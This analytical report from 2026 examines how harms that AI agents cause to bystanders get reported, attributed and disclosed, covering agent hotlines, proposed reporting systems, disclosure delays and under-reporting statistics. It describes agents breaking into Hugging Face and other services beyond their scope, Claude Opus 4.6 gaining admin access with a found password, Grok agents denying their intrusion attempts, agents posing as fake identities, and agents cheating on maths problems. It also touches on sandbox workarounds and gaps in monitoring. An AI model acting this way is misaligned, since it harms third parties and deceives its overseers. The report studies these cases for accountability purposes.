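In September 2026 the press reported on two hotlines on which AI agents can report one another. Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026) presents both as new, but Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, already had the address of one of them, his AI Contact Hotline, on his forum profile in June.

Diario Popular's *Crean líneas de alerta para que los agentes de IA denuncien* distinguishes the two services by the internet access an agent has. Greenblatt's hotline is for agents in a sandbox, a closed environment that may let them fetch web pages but not send anything. The agent writes its report into the address of the page it requests, and the hotline's server reads it from there. The agents that left their queries in Vanderbilt University's log used much the same method for a different purpose. AI Agent Hotline is for agents with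 unrestricted internet access, which can send a report with an ordinary command and mark it for publication.

Diario Popular also reports that people can file on both hotlines, but Greenblatt's own profile gives his hotline's address with the instruction "Don't use this if you aren't an AI". He asks humans to message him on the forum instead, so the bird wiki's owner should use AI Agent Hotline. That site's makers may not have had bystanders in mind either. Heute's *KI-Agenten haben jetzt eine eigene Hotline* describes a section for people that offers developers text to copy into their own agents, so that the agents will report credible signs of break-ins or stolen passwords.

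Heute gives the only figure on hotline use, which is three reports from agents. Two were about the Hugging Face incident, and one was about an incident that was not yet public. The article doesn't make clear which hotline received them, and it gives no number for reports from people.

The two Hugging Face reports are puzzling because, according to Diario Popular, an analysis by Greenblatt and the research organisation METR found that only five or six of the agents in that attack had considered reporting the others, and that none did. The reports may therefore have come from agents that read about the attack later, in which case they contain only information that was already published. Agents behaved better in a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 of them worked on 71 hard mathematical problems. One found a way to submit answers without solving anything, and many others copied it until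 one agent publicly denounced the cheating and a growing number sided with it. But the researchers had told those agents to obey the rules or risk losing their reward, and the agents could complain to one another instead of having to find a hotline.

An honest informer would help a bystander a good deal, because an agent that works alongside DataHelper may know who runs it. Her own report to a hotline is worth less, because the hotline's staff might recognise a pattern but have no vendor's logs and no power to demand them. Like her, they would have to persuade a developer to look, though a developer is more likely to take a call from the chief scientist of Redwood Research than from her.

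### Proposals for a national system

Several American proposals would give this work to a body with more authority. In March 2024, CSET proposed a framework in which organisations would have to report certain incidents, usually to a government agency, and anyone else could report voluntarily. That June, Croxton and colleagues proposed a voluntary reporting hub, probably at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), estimated to cost $10–25 million a year. Companies, researchers and the public could all use it. People filing reports could reveal their identity only to the hub's staff, who could follow up credible threats and share them with other agencies.

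Croxton and colleagues want the form to allow as much information as possible and require as little as possible. They have nervous companies in mind, but the rule would also suit bystanders well. The bird wiki's owner, for example, could submit a sentence and a time and leave the name of the model blank.

*How an AI Hotline Could Help AGs Effectively Govern AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes that state attorneys general run complaint portals for consumers. Unlike NIST, an attorney general can take a company to court. Frazier concedes that the people who write in may not represent the public, and would invite praise and neutral comments to balance the complaints. That might make the reports more representative for a chatbot with millions of users, but bystanders whom an agent has not affected seem unlikely to write in about it.

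The Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry coalition of more than 120 organisations that includes Nvidia and Cisco, is drafting a Shared AI Findings Exchange, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). Participating companies would have to disclose certain incidents with agents and preserve detailed records. Those records could help a bystander because they might still exist when her complaint arrives. But the exchange is for companies' reports about cyber incidents, which do not include insulting blog posts.

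The best argument for a public system comes from older industries. Wei and Heim examined nine, from nuclear power to healthcare, and found that eight had reporting systems beyond independent databases. Pesticides are the closest parallel to agents because they can harm people who neither bought nor sprayed them. Farm workers, doctors, poison control centres and state governments all contribute reports, since none of them sees the whole chain. Wei and Heim also cite evidence that products become safer when the public can report to a regulator, especially one that can act on the reports.

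They warn against using one reporting system for every purpose. People report their own mistakes more freely to a body that can't punish them, which is why NASA, rather than the regulator, runs American aviation's confidential reporting system. Bystanders need this protection less because they have no mistake to confess, but the developer may be more willing to open its logs to NIST than to an attorney general. Bystanders may therefore need to write to one office to get the model corrected and another to seek compensation.

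### Whether false reports would swamp it

A public system that accepts reports without a named culprit or proof invites a flood of them. *Les agents d'IA disposent désormais de plateformes sur lesquelles faire des dénonciations*, on the French developers' site Developpez, warns that a malicious or faulty AI could saturate the new hotlines with false reports, either to cripple legitimate systems or to mislead the researchers who read them. The hotlines would then need AI to sort the reports, as humorists have pointed out.

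A national system would be a larger target, and a rough calculation suggests that agents could overwhelm it. Suppose the hub that Croxton and colleagues propose spends $5 million a year on reviewers who cost $150,000 each. That pays for 33 reviewers, who could handle about 3,300 reports a week if each got through 20 a day. OpenAI's agents made roughly 13,000 edits to DseWiki in their busiest week. A swarm that filed complaints at that rate would produce about four times as many as the staff could read.

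The calculation assumes that a person has to read every report, but there are ways to avoid that. Enkrypt AI, a security vendor, runs the *Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which accepts a submission only if its staff can retrieve the source and a sentence in the source confirms what happened. Submissions that can't be verified are quarantined and left out of the count. This would stop most of a flood of reports, but it would also exclude someone who received a threatening email from an agent and has not published it.

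A national system could accept more reports without having a person read each one. Software can check whether the quoted text is on the linked page or in an archived copy, and can group reports that quote the same text. Forty complaints about one paragraph would take a reviewer little more time than one. Private emails would go into a slower queue, where a person looks at the full message and its headers. A determined forger could still plant text on a wiki and report it, so the check would establish only that the text exists, not that an AI agent wrote it.

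The hotlines had received three reports, so a shortage of reports looks like the bigger problem for now. Large numbers may still come, and the harm a false report can do then depends on how the system responds to it. People will file false reports to hurt their rivals if an unverified report leads to a public accusation or a suspended account, but they have little to gain if it leads only to a request that vendors preserve a few minutes of logs. A report that names an operator should therefore have to meet a higher standard of proof than one that contains only a text and a time. The bird wiki's owner can't name anyone, so her report could safely meet only the lower standard.

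## When the developer knows first: telling those affected

A developer sometimes finds the evidence before the bystander does. Its staff investigate an alarm or read a test log, and see that an agent has been operating on a stranger's server. They already know the model, the account and the instructions, which the owner of the bird wiki could hardly discover herself. They still have to work out whom the agent affected, how to contact that person and how soon to write.

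Some people will learn of the harm only if someone tells them. In early August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had engaged in "sustained, potentially harmful activity" aimed at real people and organisations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*. In the institute's tests, agents used fake identities with a real software maintainer. Shambaugh knew that something had attacked him, but a maintainer who has a friendly exchange with an invented contributor sees no damage and has no reason to search a log. He may go on trusting someone who doesn't exist until the tester tells him. The institute is better placed to tell him than OpenAI or Anthropic because it controls the harness.

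In October another tester, Trajectory Labs, ran experiments in which agents reached the website of Epoch AI, a research non-profit, three times. The agents used false identities to ask its employees for test answers and searched the site for passwords, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*. The first experiment began without Epoch AI's knowledge. Trajectory Labs said the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI said it had not independently verified whose models were involved. Even though the tester had come forward, Epoch AI had to take its word for the model. Both organisations said the agents had obtained no private data. Epoch AI now wants testers to get written consent beforehand, which would make most of this tracing unnecessary.

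### Working out whom an agent affected

If the victim is a website, the developer's search is easier than the bystander's. A developer that ran DataHelper itself would have the bird wiki's address in its records, along with every page the agent had created. But its agents will also have visited many sites only to read them, and notifying all of those would make the few important notices easy to miss. A sensible threshold would be to notify a site only if an agent posted something against the site's rules, used somebody else's password or key, or copied data that wasn't public.

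Finding those cases takes a lot of reading. If a person spent five minutes on each of the 141,000 transcripts Anthropic scanned, reading them all would take 11,750 hours, or about six working years. Anthropic used an AI agent instead, because of the volume and because it wanted to disclose incidents quickly. The search found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts from runs that also "turned out to have internet access", as ITPro quotes the company. Anthropic found that set in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR.

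The missed transcripts included an incident from January in which Claude Opus 4.6 found a password for a third party's machine, used it to gain administrator access, collected further credentials and changed settings. It stopped only when it had used up its token budget, the limit on how much text it could process. The mistake seems to have been in choosing which transcripts to read, since Anthropic apparently hadn't known that these runs were online. It would be safer to start with network records and list every run that contacted an outside address. The omission came to light because an outside organisation was about to look at the material.

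A developer can't simply ask the agent which systems it tried to access. NewCore, a company that sells security for AI agents, found that two of xAI's Grok Bot agents had tried 31 times in five days to get into apps connected to its employees' accounts. Grok Bot denied the attempts and had no record of them in its history, the Daily Caller News Foundation reports.

### The person behind the account

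If an agent misuses an account on a third party's service, the developer may know the service but not the account holder. On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents behind the Hugging Face intrusion had also used four accounts on four other services. They used one as a relay and staging post and another to store data, and only read from the remaining two. OpenAI promised to keep notifying "service owners". The account holders would then depend on those services to tell them.

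OpenAI's agents also took control of a container, a kind of isolated workspace, belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, Modal confirmed that its own platform was not compromised. That reassures Modal's other customers but not the one whose container the agents entered. A developer that asks only whether the platform was harmed could close the case without anyone telling that customer.

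Some of the data the agents took from Hugging Face belonged to its users, and agents copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. Hugging Face promises in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) to contact any affected parties directly "as required". The owner of a private dataset therefore needs OpenAI to tell Hugging Face what OpenAI's agents copied, and then Hugging Face to decide that its duty to notify covers that dataset.

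OpenAI's technical report refers to one of the services only as "Organization 1". An agent had obtained a publicly exposed credential for a user's account there, and agents worked through that account from 9 to 13 July. Withholding the name may be fair to the company, since OpenAI found no evidence of harm to it beyond the one account. But its users can't tell from the report that they should check their accounts, so the affected user needs a private message.

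When an agent reads a user's messages, the people who sent them may not have accounts on the product. Meta employees complained internally that Muse, the company's AI agent, had taken actions they hadn't asked for, according to Reuters' review of their posts. One realised that Muse had reminded them to answer a private message on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The sender was a bystander too, and probably only the employee could have told them what had happened. Meta called such cases isolated incidents.

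A notice also has to be believable, because an unexpected email saying that an AI agent has broken into your website looks like a scam. The developer should therefore write from its own domain, avoid asking for a password, and include details that the recipient can check, such as the exact text of an edit and the minute it appeared. The bird wiki's owner could compare these with her server log before replying. She would also want to know which model was responsible, whether the agent had copied anything, and how long the developer will keep its records.

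### How OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations

OpenAI's agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July and still active there on 13 July. When Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

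On 19 July, an alarm at OpenAI flagged unusual activity involving credentials for an internal research service. OpenAI did not yet see a connection with Hugging Face. On 20 July, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved from the Organization 1 account, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. It had also come across the name of an OpenAI server and the Organization 1 account. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July.

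The credentials served the same purpose as the planted strings Chocron and colleagues describe, because both sides had them. The server name might have led Hugging Face to OpenAI sooner, but it is unclear when Hugging Face noticed the name or how plainly it pointed to OpenAI.

The match was possible because OpenAI's staff kept a copy of the files on the Organization 1 account when removing them from public view. But in an earlier clean-up, after the agents caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt the affected service and in doing so erased notes that agents had left for one another, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Transcripts may preserve the same information, but anyone trying to establish whom the agents had contacted would have wanted the notes as well.

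OpenAI's records contained the victim's name before anyone there had made the connection. As the intrusion began, one agent reasoned: "We’re attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope." An automatic check for such reasoning might have alerted someone about a week earlier. OpenAI has since promised to devote more computing power to monitoring its agents' written reasoning.

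Even before that, in late May, an internal team saw an agent use the internet without permission and leave messages for other agents. The leaders who dealt with the outage on 5 July did not know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts these among several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The busiest week on DseWiki and the break-in at the Australian Medicare site both came after the late-May observation. Different runs may have been responsible, but checking where the agents were going might have uncovered one of these cases much sooner.

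### The delays so far

The dates for 2026 are patchy. Blank cells are unknown.

| Case | Date of the action | Who noticed | When the developer or tester knew | When it told the affected party | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| Four accounts on other services | 9–13 July for one of them | OpenAI | By 20 July for one of them | | 28 July |
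| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | | | 10 September | |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | | Anthropic | | | Summer |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | Anthropic | August | | September |
| UK AI Security Institute's tests | | | | | Early August |
| Trajectory Labs' tests on Epoch AI's site | October | | | | 13 November |

The dates when affected people were notified matter most to them but are the hardest to find. Anthropic said it had notified the parties in its fourth case, but they may have heard in August or only the day before the announcement. Hugging Face seems to have been notified fastest, but it had discovered the intrusion itself and disclosed it publicly four days before OpenAI explained who was behind it.

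In the Medicare case, 84 days passed between the break-in and the notice. Part of that was the time before OpenAI noticed what its agent had done, which would be a failure of monitoring. The rest was the time it then took to write to the Australian government, which would be a decision. If OpenAI found the break-in only during the review that followed the Hugging Face intrusion, it can't have known for much more than seven weeks before sending the notice. A bystander who receives a late notice should therefore ask when the developer first saw the evidence.

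### What a median of 70 days means

Manifold Security, a company that sells security products for AI, keeps a ledger of incidents in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. By 30 October it contained 59 public cases from July 2025 to September 2026. The median time from an agent's first action to the company's disclosure was 70 days, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*.

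Only about seven of the 59 disclosures (12%) gave the exact model and version, and just under a quarter fully explained the cause. Bastien Eymery, a vice president at Manifold, compares the disclosures to icebergs because most of the story is out of sight. Without the model's version, it is hard for anyone outside the company to judge whether the same thing could happen again with a product now on sale.

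Manifold has a commercial interest in making agents look risky, but its ledger may well understate the delay because it covers only incidents that became public. If there were one never-disclosed incident for each of the 59 in the ledger, half of all cases would have no disclosure date, and the median wait would be at least as long as the longest one in the ledger. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy non-profit, is confident that there are "likely many more" hidden incidents for each disclosed one, though nobody can count them.

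The figure also measures the wait until publication. A company may have told the victim privately weeks before, or the victim may have learned from the newspapers. Either way, 70 days is a long time for a bystander, because many server logs and most of the vendor logs described earlier would be gone by then. Hal Lonas, chief technology officer of the identity-checking company Trulioo, told IT Brew that 70 days "might as well be two years".

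The security profession's usual habits would not necessarily help a bystander. Jack Nelson, chief information security officer at the software company Ivanti, suggests using the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as a rough model. He puts customers' safety first and would often warn people who use the software before going public. But the owner of the bird wiki isn't a customer of anyone involved. The catalogue is also an awkward fit for agents. When a model uses access it shouldn't have, there may be no flaw to number and no patch to issue, as Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs points out to Infosecurity Magazine.

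### The draft Shared AI Findings Exchange

The most detailed proposal for handling such incidents is the Open Secure AI Alliance's Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE, which opened for comment on 4 August. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped write the first draft, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). They want SAFE to focus on learning rather than blame, with no single vendor controlling its findings. AI developers, companies that deploy models, cloud and tool providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure could take part. Government agencies could attend as "non-controlling observers".

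Members would have to report an incident if an AI system accessed or exploited a third party's system without authorisation or breached confidential information, or if an agent kept probing a live target after its operator suspected the probing was unauthorised. They would also have to report some near misses. Axios quotes the draft's rule that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable". A company would therefore still have to report an accident during a test, even if it believed its agent was attacking a simulation.

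Members would preserve prompts, records of the agent's steps, tool calls, identities, permissions and credentials. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice president, compares the harness to an aircraft's flight recorder because it can track everything the agent does. This record-keeping is probably the draft's best feature for attribution, because nothing currently obliges most operators to keep the harness's records.

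The draft sets several deadlines. Their use to the bird wiki's owner, who is not a member, varies a good deal.

| Deadline | What the member must do | What the wiki's owner would get |
|---|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify affected organisations | A direct warning, if she counts as one |
| 72 hours | Notify customers of a credible data exposure | Nothing, unless she is also a customer |
| Four business days | Send SAFE a confidential report | Nothing that she can read |
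| 30 days | Publish preliminary findings where appropriate | Dates and details to compare with her log |
| 90 days | Provide an update on remediation | Perhaps some idea of whether the behaviour will recur |

Cybersecurity Dive describes the 72-hour rule and reports that security, legal and investigative concerns could restrict publication of the 30-day report. These exceptions are reasonable, but a company that wants to avoid publishing can usually find a legal concern to cite.

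If reporting deadlines run from the day a company discovers an incident, OpenAI could easily have met them in the Hugging Face case. Counting from 20 July, the confidential report would have been due on 24 July and the preliminary public one on 19 August. OpenAI admitted its role after one day and published its full technical report on 26 August. The same rule would have required nothing of Anthropic until August for an incident that happened in January. Such deadlines do little to make companies look harder for incidents, and a company that rarely checks its logs would have the least to report.

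### What it offers someone who is not a member

If the agent's operator had joined, the duty to notify affected organisations would help the bird wiki's owner even if she had not joined herself. But she might not qualify as an organisation. The Linux Foundation refers to affected "organizations", while the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* promises to inform affected "parties" promptly. The final text should say "parties", because Shambaugh would be a party but hardly an organisation.

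It is also doubtful whether the incident on her wiki would be reportable. An agent that adds pages to a site anyone can edit has arguably not accessed it without authorisation, even if nobody wanted the pages. SAFE focuses mainly on break-ins, so it would leave out much of the harm that agents do with ordinary public tools.

SAFE also wouldn't reach everyone who runs agents. OpenAI and Anthropic were not members of the alliance when the draft came out. They back Akrites, a separate Linux Foundation project for fixing vulnerabilities in open-source software, according to Techzine's *Open Secure AI Alliance moves to the Linux Foundation*, so they may not object to such cooperation in principle. A hobbyist running OpenClaw on a home computer is unlikely to join, and SAFE would have no authority over that person's records.

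SAFE would give companies no formal legal protection for what they disclose. Axios reports that the alliance is counting on the security industry's habit of sharing information, and Julien Soriano of Nvidia said there had been "very little pushback". A commentary by TinyFish quotes the draft's statement that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights" and argues that a plaintiff's lawyer could demand the records a company preserves for SAFE. SAFE is modelled on an aviation system that removes identities before reports enter its database.

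The lack of protection discourages companies from joining, but it helps a bystander who wants compensation. If the law shielded everything a member handed over, she might lose the best evidence of what the agent did to her. A workable compromise would keep the confidential report out of court while leaving the underlying logs available. Companies could then explain their mistakes to one another fairly freely, and bystanders would not lose any evidence because a company joined SAFE.

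In early September, SAFE was still a proposal, listed on the alliance's website as a request for comments. The alliance had just moved from Nvidia to the Linux Foundation.

### Why developers wait, and how convincing the reasons are

OpenAI's main explanation is the amount of material. It told ITPro in September that it was reviewing cases according to the type and severity of their impact on third parties, and that it was also examining less serious abuse such as spam-like activity. This is a sensible order for an investigation, but it would put the bird wiki near the end of the queue. OpenAI doesn't need to finish investigating before it sends a first notice. Two sentences and a list of edits would be enough for the wiki's owner to save her logs. OpenAI can evidently send many notices, since The Business Times reported that it had alerted more than 100 groups.

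OpenAI also cited the lack of a common standard for reporting misalignment, and its own framework appeared six days after it notified the Australian government. The lack of a standard explains why companies disagree over what to publish and in how much detail, but it is a poor reason for not telling a government that an agent has broken into its website. People have long expected such notice after an ordinary intrusion. OpenAI's tendency to treat such behaviour as a research matter may have contributed to the delay, since a research paper can wait until the results are complete.

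Security is a better reason, at least for withholding technical details. The agents had used previously unknown flaws in other companies' software, and publishing a full account before they were fixed could have helped other attackers. Lonas accepts that the right delay depends on the type of incident and how long it takes to "shore up" the weakness. But a developer can tell a victim which systems an agent entered, and when, without publishing instructions for repeating the attack.

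Uncertainty justifies some delay too. On 19 July, OpenAI had an alarm but no sign that it concerned Hugging Face. If it had written to every company its agents might have reached, most would have searched their systems and found nothing. By the next day it had found Hugging Face's credentials in the files, and it contacted the company before it was sure that the two incidents were the same. That seems about the right amount of evidence to wait for.

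Legal risk is the reason companies are least likely to give. California filed a complaint against OpenAI on 17 November and is one of a dozen states suing the company over an alleged lack of safety measures, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. The state wants civil penalties for damage it alleges OpenAI's models caused, and refers to the Hugging Face intrusion. Its Department of Justice accuses the company of having "knowingly tested highly cyber-capable AI models without proper oversight". OpenAI did not immediately respond to the news service's request for comment.

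OpenAI's own reports are an obvious source of evidence against it, so other developers may conclude from the case that it is safer to say little. But California also accuses OpenAI of misleading consumers and the public, and silence would hardly be a defence to that. The case may also do little for the people whose accounts and data the agents used. Civil penalties ordinarily go to the state, so anyone who wants compensation may have to bring their own claim, and they first have to learn that an agent affected them.

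Schneier argues that a company can no more avoid liability by blaming a rogue agent than a dog's owner can by blaming the dog. Whether or not a court accepts that comparison, the developer is often the only one who knows that its agent has caused harm. It should write to the affected person as soon as it has a specific reason to think that its agent harmed them, and correct the details later if necessary. If it waits 70 days to be certain, the logs that the person would need to check may be gone, whereas a mistaken notice wastes an hour of their time.

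## What a bystander's report can show about how a model behaves

A developer can judge how its model behaves from the cases of harm it learns about, through bystanders or its own logs, and from a lack of such cases. If the bird wiki's owner writes to the wrong company, or her complaint stops at a cloud provider's abuse desk, the developer never learns about the three hundred pages and its record looks clean.

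### How a quiet record becomes evidence of safety

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), it has to justify a conclusion about the outcome, so showing that the developer followed a standard or ran the best available tests isn't enough. It must also state the conditions under which the argument holds. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Engineers in such industries maintain them until the system goes out of service.

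Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, covers the risk that the model, acting on its own, tampers with an organisation's systems or decisions and so contributes to a later catastrophe. Part of the evidence is the lack of warning signs from earlier models. Anthropic reasons that so many people had used Claude Opus 4.5 and its predecessors that somebody would probably have noticed if one of them had consistently pursued harmful goals. Because Opus 4.6 resembles Opus 4.5 in training and capabilities, Anthropic considers this lack of warning signs reassuring about the new model too.

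METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 is very low. METR was confident in this partly because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. But METR thought Opus 4.5's good behaviour did not provide strong assurance about Opus 4.6, because the two models differed too much.

A lack of reports is reasonable evidence that disasters aren't happening inside large organisations, where they are hard to miss. Even where it doesn't monitor a model directly, Anthropic expects to hear about "a significant fraction of highly-consequential incidents" from the users affected. The reporting channels it lists are emails, social media posts and thumbs-down buttons in its apps. A bystander such as the bird wiki's owner isn't a user, so she has no such button, and she would email Anthropic only if she had guessed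 that the agent ran on Claude. A lack of reports is therefore much weaker evidence that agents don't harm bystanders.

A lack of alarms can also mean that the monitor is broken. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, according to a blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The gap concerned chemical and biological risks, but a similar one could go unnoticed in any monitor that seldom raises an alarm. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which is about AI systems with physical bodies, lists other reasons for a lack of recorded harm, including limited use, cautious operators, incomplete reporting and chance.

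A developer can also leave this evidence out. In a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) excluded most of what it had learned from Claude Opus 4's public use so that the analysis would apply more easily to later models.

### One event, a tendency and a rate

A bystander's report may support a claim that an agent did something, that a particular model tends to do it, or that the model does it at a certain rate. Each claim requires different evidence, though people easily treat support for one as support for another.

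| Claim | Evidence it requires | Who is likely to have it |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent did this | Authentic records, such as the exact text, the time and a server log | The bystander and the platform |
| This model tends to do it | The model version, the instructions and the harness, ideally with repeated runs | The operator and the vendor |
| The model does it this often | A count of harmful acts and a count of comparable runs | The vendor, if anyone |

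*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) sets similar requirements for data from real-world use, which should be recent, authentic and traceable to a version of the system. The bird wiki's owner can help show that her data is recent and authentic, but she can't identify the version.

Even a fully documented event shows only that a model can behave a certain way in certain circumstances. Establishing a tendency requires varying the circumstances. Anthropic did this after Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems during a cyber exercise. The model had repeatedly reasoned that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence to the contrary. Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, and the model still took offensive actions. Its mistaken belief that it was in a simulation therefore can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic could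 run this test because it had the transcript, which it has since published so that others can build on the analysis.

Calculating how often a model behaves a certain way also requires knowing the number of runs in which it could have done so. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic flagged 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts, about 2%, for closer review. No outsider could have counted the other 98%. But dividing the number of incidents by 481 million would probably make the behaviour look too rare, since the model may have had no opportunity to reach a stranger's system in many of those runs.

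Public incident counts don't show how often AI causes harm, because they don't record how much it is used. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites the Stanford AI Index, which recorded 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. It calls these figures severe underestimates, which is plausible. It also considers the rise a sign that deployment is outpacing safety work, but that doesn't follow from the counts. Incidents rose by 55% from 2024 to 2025, and if AI use grew faster than that, recorded incidents per use fell.

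The counts also include many cases of deliberate misuse. The AI Risk Repository attributed 211 of the 370 incidents it counted in 2025 to malicious actors, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). Such cases may reveal more about the users than about what a model does when nobody asks it to cause harm.

### Applying the distinction to MJ Rathbun and DseWiki

The public record is fairly good evidence that an agent attacked Shambaugh, but it can't support a claim about any particular model, because the operator had switched between several. Even if the operator now named one, the statement would be anonymous and might be mistaken, and any vendor log that could confirm it has probably been deleted.

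Even if a developer knew that the agent ran on its model, it would still have to separate the model's contribution from that of the instructions. The Shamblog links to a comparison of the agent's combative SOUL.md file with OpenClaw's default version. The developer could give the model a rejected code change 200 times with each file and count the hostile posts. Similar counts would suggest that the model was responsible, while a large difference would show that the instructions mattered. If the model wrote no hostile posts with either file, the reconstruction would be missing something, perhaps an order from the operator or something the agent had picked up on Moltbook.

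The experiment would measure a rate only under those conditions. Nobody knows how many other OpenClaw agents had a proposal rejected that month and moved on to the next project.

The evidence from DseWiki is better in one respect, because OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own. But Ars Technica reports that the outside researchers lacked the agents' chains of thought and acknowledged that they did not fully understand what the agents had done. For example, an agent that used a name almost identical to the administrator's may have meant to deceive people, or it may have copied a name that seemed to get edits accepted, and the post would look the same in either case. The word "swarm" in three posts is equally poor evidence that the agents had a common plan.

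Investigators of the Hugging Face attack had much more evidence. METR (2026) received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files. A small fraction of the activity was still missing from the data, and the transcripts were so long that METR had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

DseWiki doesn't provide a rate either, because agents that did their research without touching a wiki left no trace there. If the agents were in training, as Willison believes, they may not all have been the same version of the model, because training changes it.

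### What a million quiet runs show

Suppose a developer has received no matched report from a million runs and wants to know how common harmful acts might still be. The percentages in this example are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for AI agents. Of 1,000 harmful acts:

- bystanders notice 500 (50%);
- they recognise 200 of those as an agent's work (40%);
- they report 40 of those (20%);
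- somebody matches 4 of those reports to the right model (10%).

Only 0.4% of harmful acts would reach the developer as a matched report.

Let *r* be the rate of harmful acts per run, *n* the number of runs and *p* the share of harmful acts that reach the developer. Each run has a chance of *rp* of producing a matched report, so the chance of receiving none is

(1 − *rp*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*nrp*).

The 95% upper bound is the rate at which complete silence would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, this happens when *nrp* = 3, which gives

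*r* ≈ 3/(*np*).

With a million runs and *p* = 0.004, the bound is 3 in 4,000, or 750 harmful acts per million runs. A developer that assumed every harmful act would be reported to it would calculate 3 per million, which is too low by a factor of 250.

If there were a single matched report, the best estimate would be about 250 harmful acts in the million runs, with a 95% range of roughly 6 to 1,400.

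The formula shows where improvements would help most. Each row below except the last changes only one of the percentages.

| Improvement | Share reaching the developer | Upper bound per million runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 750 |
| Bystanders notice every harmful act | 0.8% | 375 |
| They recognise every agent | 1% | 300 |
| They report every agent they recognise | 2% | 150 |
| Somebody matches every report to its model | 4% | 75 |
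| All four | 100% | 3 |

Matching is the weakest step in this example, so agent identifiers and log searches would improve the evidence more than a campaign encouraging people to complain. If real bystanders report only 2% of the agents they recognise, the campaign would matter more.

The formula holds only if the runs are independent and equally likely to cause harm. Agents that copy one another, as the DseWiki agents did, are not independent. If the million runs came in 1,000 batches, with every agent in a batch behaving alike, the developer would have only 1,000 independent observations. Even if every harmful act were reported to the developer, an absence of reports could rule out only a rate above about 3 in 1,000 batches.

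It also assumes that *p* is known and the same for every harmful act. The developer is much more likely to hear about obvious harm, such as a public insult, than about a friendly exchange between a maintainer and an invented contributor. A single average would hide this difference. A lack of reports is therefore some evidence that public insults are rare, but almost no evidence that invented contributors are.

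Hazell and Shakir's 2006 review of 37 studies found that a median of 94% of adverse drug reactions went unreported, so about 6% were reported. The figure in the example is similar: bystanders report 4% of harmful acts, before anyone tries to match the reports to a model. But a doctor who reports a reaction usually knows what the patient took, while a bystander often can't name the model, and nine-tenths of the reports in the example are lost at the matching stage. Drug reactions can be harder to notice, though, because they can look like ordinary illness, while three hundred pages on a bird wiki are hard to overlook.

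Developers could estimate *p*. OpenAI has alerted more than 100 groups about its agents' activity, so it could count how many had complained to it before being alerted. If it had alerted exactly 100 and none had complained first, the same rule would put *p* below about 3%. The estimate would include only cases that OpenAI's searches found and would measure all four steps together, but it would be much better than a guess. A safety case that cites a lack of incidents should include such an estimate.

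### Whose harm gets reported

Shambaugh writes clearly and had a blog where he could publish his evidence. Most people harassed by an agent will be less able to report what happened. A reader calling herself Miss Kitty commented on The Shamblog that 300 bots with her personal information had sent her insults until she had to delete a social media page. She blamed a stalker and wrote that the police weren't equipped to deal with it and that websites didn't care. It is unclear whether language models ran those bots, and she may have lost any evidence when she deleted the page.

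Reports also over-represent agents that are easy to trace. If one vendor signs its agents' requests and another lets its agents pass as ordinary Chrome users, bystanders will send more complaints to the first, even if both vendors' agents behave equally badly. A regulator who ranked vendors by complaint count would reward the one that hides its agents. Report counts are useful for comparing vendors only if their agents are about equally easy to trace.

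Publicity also affects how many sites are known. After the DseWiki report, volunteers found sites with activity both before and after the period it covered, according to Fortune. The count rose in September because people had started searching, so the increase is not evidence that agents had become more active.

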